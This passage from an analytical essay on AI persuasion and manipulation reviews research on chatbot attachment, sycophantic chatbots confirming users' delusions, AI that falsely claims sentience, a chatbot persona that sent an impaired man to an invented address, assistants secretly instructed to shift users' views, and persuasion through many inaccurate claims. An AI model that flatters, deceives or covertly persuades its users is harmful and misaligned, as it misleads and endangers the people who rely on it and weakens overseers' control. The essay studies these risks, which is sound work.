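| Belief that AI is really conscious | +4.9 points |
| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 points |
| Helpfulness | no detectable difference |

Because the AI's manner was randomly assigned, it must have caused these differences. The effects are modest, and moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest. The subject of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's manner did. Reliance was 8.6 points higher among people randomly assigned to discuss emotional matters than among those who discussed politics. Over the month, that gap widened, while the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. The researchers classed 23%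 of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they came to want the AI more while liking it less.

Of this trial's results, the change in beliefs about consciousness most closely resembles Altman's idea of accidental persuasion. It appeared after a month of conversations but not after a single one. However, the warm versions of the AI sometimes claimed to have lived through things, so participants had received repeated hints that the AI had experiences.

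Some participants in the trial used a version that remembered their earlier chats. They clearly noticed the memory, but it had almost no effect on their attachment, which counts against the idea that an AI gains influence by getting to know someone. The trial covered only a month of short chats, much less than Daniel's assistant has on file, so a fuller record might matter more. It also didn't test the crucial step, whether attached participants would accept a false claim.

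People's own characters, as well as the AI's, affect how dependent they become. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who trusted the chatbot and felt drawn to it at the start became more dependent. So surveys that find heavy users are more attached can't show that the use caused the attachment. Loneliness can lead to both heavy use and attachment, as with a participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) who was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

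### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

In the worst reported cases, people have acted on what a chatbot told them. The Decoder describes a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man in New Jersey who became obsessed with a chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger. It gave him an invented address where they could meet, and he fell on the way there and later died of his injuries. The chatbot influenced him through a relationship, with no sign of a brilliant argument, but his impairment made him unusually easy to mislead.

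Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to last much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. Because the study included only people who reported harm and had no comparison group, it can't be used to determine how often chatbots cause such harm or whether sycophancy is rarer in harmless conversations.

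A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, Claude did something that could severely distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The researchers consider the second figure a lower bound, because people who are misled often don't come back to say so. Both figures count conversations, so they don't show what share of users is affected.

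Two of the study's findings support the long-trust view. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it. Users also rated conversations with such potential more highly, so companies that train models on user approval may encourage the problem. But Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what users already believed. In the politician's case, by contrast, the AI chooses the belief and leads a reluctant person to it.

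Hospital records suggest that severe cases are rare. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one American medical centre. It found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, or 0.013%. Clinicians don't always ask about chatbots, so the true number may be higher. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but that figure includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

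The chatbot's contribution is harder to establish. Someone who is becoming psychotic may turn to a chatbot because nobody else will listen. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some would fall ill while using one even if it had no effect. Drugs or lack of sleep can also bring on an episode. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice, but it attributes his illness to substance use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

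In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible but provisional explanation that a vulnerable person's heavy use combines with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors. The hospital cases fit this fairly well. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. Even in those three, the notes can't show whether the person would have become ill without the chatbot.

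## The view that persuasion has a low ceiling

Most people who use chatbots do not end up deluded or robbed, and sceptics doubt that cleverer chatbots would make these outcomes much more common. They think people are hard to persuade against their will, and that good human persuaders already achieve most of what anyone could. If so, a superintelligence that knew everything about Daniel might still fail to persuade him.

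### The prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

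Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that an AI could talk some people out of £2,000, as fraudsters already do. They only expect it to do no better than a trained human. They also leave out persuasion where the listener has nothing to lose, so an AI could beat every debater in the world on questions of policy without disproving their claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a low ceiling mainly because they believe that people are already close to the limit of possible performance in both forecasting and persuasion. Computers beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, and people are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real tasks are like this. They expect many others to have a high "irreducible error", which is the error that remains however skilled the performer is, because the outcome is partly random. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates computational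 limits on people, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research, but he doesn't include persuasion among the examples. In text conversations, persuasion has turned out to be a little like chess, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI lost its advantage over coached debaters, and only tied with them, when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

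The essay also criticises the existing tests. In one evaluation of dangerous capabilities, some participants only reported whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. Neither measure shows that an AI could get someone to do something dangerous. Whether an AI could do this matters a good deal to Narayanan and Kapoor, because people can more easily keep control of an AI that can't persuade its overseers.

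Randomness limits a persuader less than it limits a forecaster, however. A forecaster has to commit to an answer before the election, while a persuader who fails on Monday can try again on Tuesday. Suppose Daniel would give in on 2% of evenings, and each evening were independent of the others. Over 100 evenings, the chance that he gives in at least once is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

In practice, attempts on different evenings aren't independent, since a man who has refused forty times has probably blocked the number. But an AI can keep trying long after a human would give up. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "limited patience" as a minor human weakness, and say it is unclear how much their prediction should allow for it. It may be more than a minor weakness when the attempt to persuade one person lasts several months.

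Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have given people the best possible forecasting skills. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they never meant biological limits. Human ability, as they see it, includes training and tools, including AI, so progress in AI can improve human performance as well as that of AI systems. They defend the claim about forecasting in some detail but add no separate argument about persuasion.

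In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens objects that this makes the view true by definition, because any gain in AI also counts as a gain for the people using it. The objection is partly fair. Researchers could test the original prediction, because it compares AI with trained humans using simple tools. But a criminal using a powerful AI is also a human with a tool, and crediting the criminal with the success would not help Daniel.

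The same critic points out that protein structure prediction stalled at around 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and that speed had not been the obstacle. So a plateau in human performance is poor evidence of a limit. The critic also thinks events are already falsifying the prediction about persuasion, and cites suicides linked to chatbots. Those deaths are evidence that some people come to serious harm, but they don't show whether a trained human would have influenced the same people less.

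### Evolved resistance to persuasion

Other sceptics, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, rely on biology. The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier hold that people have evolved mechanisms of "epistemic vigilance", which evaluate what others tell them. Natural selection should have favoured people who could sort good information from bad, because they could learn from others without being easily deceived. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* explains that this ability matters more for speech than for sight, because our eyes evolved to inform us reliably, whereas other people have their own incentives.

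The most basic of these mechanisms compares a message with what the listener already believes. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* calls this plausibility checking and holds that the more a message conflicts with a person's beliefs, the more likely they are to reject it. Other mechanisms assess whether the source is competent and means well. People also judge reliability from the voice, and *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* identifies a pattern of intonation, shared across languages, that leads listeners to judge a speaker unsure or dishonest.

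The sceptics' best answer to Bostrom's comparison of people with beetles is probably that people have always lived among others who wanted something from them, whereas beetles did not evolve among trap makers. It would be surprising if a simple sequence of words could make most people hand over their savings, because someone would have found it long ago and the people it worked on would have done badly.

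Vigilant people can still be persuaded through trust or argument. They accept a surprising claim from someone they consider honest and well informed, or when an argument shows that it fits with what they already accept. An AI could be strong at both. Daniel's assistant has earned his trust with a year of good advice, and it can produce relevant facts faster than any human. The theory therefore mainly rules out persuasion that bypasses trust and argument, and it doesn't estimate how far a trusted or well-informed persuader could shift someone's views.

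The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, finds it reassuring that AI persuades by supplying facts. If persuasion needs evidence, he argues, what people can come to believe will "ultimately ground out on what can reasonably be claimed". That limit holds if somebody checks the evidence. Alone at eleven at night, Daniel judges what is reasonable by what he has in front of him, which could include a letter from his lender that the AI has forged.

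People's defences also have gaps. According to *Majority rules*, a review of how people weigh the opinions of groups, people only sometimes take into account whether several informants depend on the same source. An AI could exploit this by writing both the think tank report and the angry emails that seem to confirm it, as in the story of the politician and the adviser. Written messages have no intonation to give away a lie, and synthetic speech need not falter during one. Alexander's point about evolution applies here too, since evolution would not have made people's defences any better than they needed to be against the persuaders of the time.

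### The record of human persuaders

Sceptics say that nobody in history has repeatedly come close to extreme persuasion. If it were possible, one might expect a few people to have done so. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, in favourable circumstances, and none repeated this in country after country. Hypnosis depends heavily on people wanting it to work. In sales, beyond a fairly low level of skill, success seems to come mostly from finding the right customers and making many attempts.

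Selection could explain much of the apparent power of cult leaders, who seem to be exceptions to the low ceiling on persuasion. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 500 is lonely or lost enough to give up a job and savings for almost any group that welcomes them warmly. A recruiter who approaches 10,000 people will gain about 20 devoted followers. He will seem to outsiders to have an extraordinary hold over people, but his chance of recruiting a randomly chosen person is 0.2%.

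Lyndon Johnson is a better counterexample. As leader of the US Senate in the 1950s, he had to win the votes of particular senators, including reluctant ones. He was famous for knowing what each of them wanted, but he could often give it to them, so bargaining accounted for much of his success.

This record is good evidence that humans have no general power to command strangers. It is weaker evidence about an AI that works on one person for a long time, because humans have seldom tried that. A skilled persuader's time is expensive, and few would spend a year on an unwilling man with £2,000 to lose. None could read all his messages and talk to him every day while doing the same to a thousand others. Human persuaders who do make a long effort usually pick someone who seems likely to respond, so few cases resemble an attempt on Daniel. Past failures therefore don't settle whether a patient AI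 would succeed.

### Why political campaigns have small effects

Political campaigns provide better measurements of persuasion than history does, and the measured effects are mostly small. *On or off topic*, a study of targeted advertising, cites work by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who found that campaign messages have very little effect on election results, and sometimes none. By election day, voters have heard so many arguments that another one has little effect.

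In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), however, a single video had a substantial effect on the views of people who watched it. The researchers randomly assigned 5,198 people to an unrelated video, a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees, or a text chat in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the same policy. The table gives the effects on support for immigrants' access to college and benefits, measured on a five-point scale and compared with the unrelated video.

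| Persuader | Immediately afterwards | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.36 points | 0.21 points |
| Teacher's video | 0.35 points | 0.20 points |

Both raised the share of people who supported the lower fees by about 13 percentage points. The chatbot did equally well whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human, so people's vigilance didn't make them discount an AI. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. These results suggested in 2025 that AI had no special advantage, but they are now out of date because Hackenburg and colleagues have found that newer models beat every group of human persuaders they tested.

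Several factors probably explain why these effects are so much larger than the tiny ones in elections. In an election, the other side advertises too, and people have firmer views about parties than about college fees. Chen and colleagues also emphasise that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Everybody in the experiment received the message because the researchers paid them to take part, whereas real campaigns spend most of their effort on getting people's attention. Including the cost of getting that attention, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that campaigns would find chatbot persuasion much harder to expand.

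There is more direct evidence of a ceiling for short messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 24 language models of very different sizes wrote 720 messages on American political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, but each increase in size brought a smaller gain. According to Bocconi University, reading one message of about 200 words moved people by 5.77 percentage points on average, roughly as much as a message written by a human. There may be a limit to how much anyone can persuade a reader in 200 words if the reader can't reply. This ceiling needn't apply to a conversation, where the AI can find out why the person disagrees and respond to that.

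### Reach, repetition and the single target

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* generalizes the argument about attention. The total effect of a message is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on each. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. For example, a message that reaches a million people and moves each by 1 point has over thirty times the total effect of one that reaches 10,000 people and moves each by 3.

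Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect that most people will keep reading little political news however much AI they use, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale.

This argument is strong for elections, but it hardly applies to an attempt to manipulate one person. The manipulator has only Daniel to reach, and an assistant that he consults every day already has his attention. A stranger's AI would still have to get him to answer the phone. Nyhan and colleagues also expect AI to matter most in politics where it helps people with few resources monitor others and produce content. A long attempt to manipulate one person requires both, because someone has to keep watching him and writing to him.

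Repetition could matter even more than reach. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 89% of it survives each week. Suppose the chatbot talked to someone once a week, and each conversation added as much as the first. The total would then level off at

1 / (1 − 0.89) ≈ 9

times the effect of one conversation, which would take a person across most of the five-point scale. This is almost certainly too high, because the later conversations would repeat old arguments to someone who had already heard them and might be tired of the subject. If repeats added nothing, the total would never rise above the effect of the first conversation. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media add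 up over many exposures. For persuasive AI, the answer would make a great difference, and an experiment with one conversation can't provide it.

Small average effects can also hide large effects on a few people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect but did affect turnout in particular subgroups. This matters for an attempt on Daniel only if he is already in a susceptible group, or if the AI can find when and on what subject he is unusually easy to sway.

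## How far AI systems already out-persuade people, and how long it lasts

Until 2025, experiments suggested that AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants, and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. One of the seven was the study in which a chatbot only matched a teacher's video. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in more than half of the comparisons the AI wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation. Newer models have since been clearly more persuasive than people in live conversation.

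### The contest with expert persuaders

The best evidence comes from four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three experiments, an AI or a human persuader discussed one of ten British policy questions with a stranger by text, for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the stranger whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue by giving information.

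The human side was strong. Experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with a neutral chat.

| Persuader | Background and preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Instructions to argue with facts | 13.9 points |
| Coached elite debaters | Practice against the AI, a record of their own results, and examples of what the AI would have written | 9.7 points |
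| Elite debaters | World championship debating, plus about 90 minutes of practice chats | 8.3 points |
| Selected laypeople | Victory in a four-round online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations, a week with the issues, pay of £140 an hour | 6.9 points |
| Random laypeople | No special skill | 4.7 points |

In the latest version of the analysis, the AI led the elite debaters by 6.0 points within their own experiment, more than the 4.6 Clark reported.

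Skill helps, since coached debaters had twice the effect of random laypeople. But persuaders of the same kind hardly differed, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A debater two standard deviations above the average elite debater would still have moved people by less than 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who exceeded the AI's average. This partly fits the sceptics' idea that good human persuaders are all close to a limit. But the limit seems to be on how much a person can type in a quarter of an hour, because an AI moved the same listeners further.

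The contest restricted human persuaders in ways that favoured the AI. To keep chatbot text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaigner can paste from a file of prepared answers. The contest also didn't include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might have done better than debaters.

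### Why the AI won

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second. Elite debaters sent about 54 words per message, after a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers limited one version of the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait 92 seconds before each reply. This reduced its effect by 4.2 points, leaving it level with the coached debaters, who were 4.1 points behind the unrestricted AI.

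Participants thought the slower AI's arguments were weaker than the faster AI's and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points out of 100 in each case. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell only about half as much, and they found the slower AI more human. So warmth doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the faster AI's lead.

The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no remaining difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

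Whether the claims were true made little difference. Accurate claims alone accounted for 75% of the differences in results, less than all claims together. Participants also seemed unable to tell which claims were false, because those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. So in a late-night call, Daniel could not count on false statements about his loan sounding different from true ones.

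If claims work in this way, they bring diminishing returns. The AI's effect rose by 4.2 points as its claims increased from 12 to 37, which is about 2.6 points for each doubling. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this rate continued:

effect ≈ 13.9 + 2.6 × log₂(claims / 37).

An AI would then need about 190 claims to move people by 20 points and about 2,800 to move them by 30. Nobody could take in 2,800 claims in one conversation, so an AI would need some other way to move people much further.

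Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why the number of claims matters, and their data can't separate them. Each claim may persuade people a little more. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. If the AI mainly needs to find the argument Daniel cares about, a file on him could replace much of the search, but the file adds little if the number of claims is what impresses him.

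Slowing the AI also doesn't prove that claims are the cause, because the restriction changed both the length and the timing of its messages. Experiments that randomly varied the AI's instructions provide a better test.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of such experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They recruited 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once, to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They randomly assigned which model each person talked to, whether it had extra training in persuasion, and which of eight sets of instructions it followed. The conversations averaged nine minutes.

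| Change | Effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence, where the basic prompt only asked the AI to be persuasive | 8.3 points | +2.3 points |
| Choosing the most promising of several draft replies, in open-source models | 7.3 points | +2.3 points |
| The same method in commercial models | 9.8 points | +0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 10.6 points | +1.6 points |
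| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 8.6 points | +3.5 points |

The last row shows how much persuasiveness can depend on post-training, in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the difference in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points that a hundredfold increase in computing power was estimated to add. Among commercial models, size alone didn't reliably predict persuasiveness.

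The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would move a listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is a crude form of rehearsal on a simulated person, though the simulation represents participants in general rather than someone like Daniel. This method made a small version of Meta's Llama, small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A criminal could get that result without access to a leading company's model, so the company's safeguards wouldn't stop them. Training models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no clear gain, and personal data about the listener added only 0.43 points.

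Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for a model with the most effective combination of these features, or 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The model's conversations contained about 22 checkable claims each, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. But when the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A company could therefore make its model more accurate without necessarily making it less persuasive, though this would help mainly when the model argues for something true.

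### Seven models and campaign advertisements

Advertisements are a more practical comparison than world champion debaters, because political campaigns rarely send such debaters to talk to voters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American issues: lower college fees for illegal immigrants and a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The study measured the share of people who took the persuader's side, so its percentages aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

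In August 2025, four AI models raised support for lower immigration fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's was estimated at 5.9. The immigration comparison is more reliable because a technical fault stopped the wage video from playing, so the researchers took its effect from their earlier study and adjusted for differences between the participants.

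However, the conversations took longer than the video. A typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, which take several minutes to read. The experiment shows that a campaign could achieve more with a chatbot than with a short video if voters were willing to talk to it, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was more persuasive per minute.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on people who held the opposite view, this time without an advertisement for comparison. Claude had the largest effect overall and Grok the smallest. The researchers reused the information prompt that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments, but surprisingly, its effect depended on the model.

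| Model | Plain instruction to persuade | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

These estimates are imprecise, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in August, from 17.1 to 12.7, so the result for GPT-5 probably isn't due to chance. When the researchers had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies, the use of explicit sources and numbers had no clear link with changes of opinion. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link. The change of opinion may have led to the suggestion, since a chatbot can more naturally suggest a next step to someone who is already being persuaded.

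This weakens the case for claim density as a general explanation. Claim density fits the expert contest very well, and the randomized experiments in *Levers* support it, but telling a model to use more information can evidently make it less persuasive. Plausibly, a long list of figures displaces something else the model does well, perhaps suggesting an action, which GPT-5 was unusually likely to do when it had only the plain instruction.

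### From opinions to money

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The AI persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give than the canvassers did, and those who gave donated about 13p more on average. This is the clearest sign so far that the AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers. But the stakes were low, and few people object to helping children.

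A model's effect on opinions may also be a poor predictor of its effect on actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found that those that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second experiment, the correlation between the two effects across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero. Conversations packed with information, which are very effective at changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to act. Ranking models by how far they shift opinions could therefore be a poor way to judge which of them could get someone to send money.

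### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from their first three experiments rate their attitudes again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

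About a seventh of the AI's effect had thus survived. That is more than one might expect, since a rapid stream of long messages leaves people little time to think, and opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade sooner. That some of the effect lasted also suggests that participants hadn't simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. More survives over shorter periods. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

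How much this fading matters depends on what the manipulator wants. The call from Daniel's sister only had to work until he pressed "send". When the AI tried to make a politician distrust an adviser, the distrust had to last until the adviser was gone. A change in someone's politics has to last for years to be useful to the manipulator.

### Whether repeated conversations add up

A persuader can make up for fading by coming back. Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI has one persuasive conversation a month with the same person, that each one adds 13 points, and that 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The total is 13 points after the first conversation, 18.2 after the second and 20.3 after the third, and it approaches

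13 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points.

That would move a fairly firm opponent, at 30 on the scale, to 52, which is barely in favour. As with the earlier weekly example, this figure could be too high if the arguments go stale. It could also be too low, because part of the effect evidently fades much more slowly than the rest and could build up over many conversations. If 60% of what remained disappeared every month, only about 0.01% of the effect would be left after ten months, but the follow-up found about 14%.

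No experiment has tested whether full persuasive conversations compound in this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) recorded 770 Italians in four weekly conversations with an AI about the same topic, such as climate change. But the study had no control group, so it can't separate persuasion from ordinary changes in opinion.

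The nearest test is a field experiment that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published in November 2026 as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and more than 3,000 American voters used it for a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that had been secretly instructed to change their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued briefly against their view whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used the ordinary assistant, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

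| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Change in share taking the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The weekly surveys showed no build-up over time. This is only weak evidence against the view that a trusted assistant could slowly lead its user astray, because people were exposed to very little persuasion. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned. When it did come up, the relevant sentences totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the AI in the open conversation. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about the effect of passing remarks, but little about what would happen if someone had the open conversation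 eight times.

Some of the other results are stronger evidence against slow, hidden influence. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to persuade them had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views moved no further. Participants also rated the secretly persuasive assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to push harder to have much effect, which would make the persuasion easier for users and outside auditors to detect.

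That conclusion fits a company with millions of users better than an attack on Daniel. An auditor who sends test questions to an assistant might never trigger an instruction that applies to one man. Daniel's debts also come up every week, so his assistant would have regular chances to persuade him. Hidden persuasion, it seems, can work when the subject is sure to come up. In a separate test on the same platform, participants had to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. Their views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained after three weeks.

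### Superhuman persuasion without superpersuasion

These experiments show that current AI is more persuasive than expert humans, including experts who have practised against it, in typed conversations with strangers about public policy. When the AI had to write at human speed, it only tied. A sceptic could object that the definition of superhuman persuasion requires a comparison under the same conditions, but writing quickly is part of the AI's ability, and nobody who wanted to influence Daniel would slow it down. The tie does show that, sentence for sentence, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-coached person.

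Superpersuasion would require getting people to do something they would normally refuse to do, and none of the experiments tested that. The most persuasive combination in the *Levers* experiments moved opponents by 26 points on average, on questions where changing their minds had no practical consequences for them. In the expert contest, fewer than half of opponents (48%) ended up supporting the stance they had opposed. They had volunteered for a conversation, and could agree without paying a tax, losing a friend or explaining themselves to anyone.

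Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their human persuaders were all strangers, and that an AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. Daniel's real sister would type no faster than a debater and would probably argue less well, but no one has tested whether an AI could talk him out of something she had told him.

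## What an AI can learn about a person from their data

Unlike Daniel's sister, who grew up with him, an AI would have to learn about him from his data. How well it could do so depends on what it is trying to infer. Guessing a fact or trait, such as that he is in debt or worries a lot, is easier than predicting his answer to a question, such as whether he trusts his bank. Predicting how he would react to a new attempt to influence him, such as a phone call on Thursday night, is harder still. An AI that rehearses on a simulated Daniel needs to predict his reactions, because it has to know which of its messages would persuade the real Daniel.

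### Traits from Facebook Likes

Fairly trivial data can reveal a good deal about a person. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 each, to predict their personal attributes. It compressed the pattern of who liked what into 100 numbers per person and made the predictions from those numbers by regression. The model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases and gay from straight men in 88%. It was much less accurate (60%) at predicting whether someone's parents had separated before that person turned 21. Few of the useful Likes had an obvious connection to the attribute they predicted. For example, liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

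Each of these percentages is the chance that the model correctly tells apart two people, one from each group, so guessing would score 50%. Picking out the members of a small group from a whole population is much harder. Suppose that 4% of people have a hidden debt, and that a model separates them from everyone else as well as the model using Likes separated gay from straight men. If the model's scores follow a bell curve in each group, a cutoff that catches 80% of the people with a hidden debt also flags about 20% of everyone else. Only about one in seven of the people flagged will have a hidden debt. That would be useful to a fraudster with a long list of numbers to call, but it is a poor way to find out whether one particular person, such as Daniel, has a hidden debt.

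Likes also predicted personality, though less well. The correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores was 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, and lower for the other traits. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used a larger sample and reported an average correlation of 0.56, against 0.49 for judgements by people's Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 Likes to judge someone's personality more accurately than a colleague could, 70 to do better than a friend, 150 to do better than a relative and 300 to do better than a spouse.

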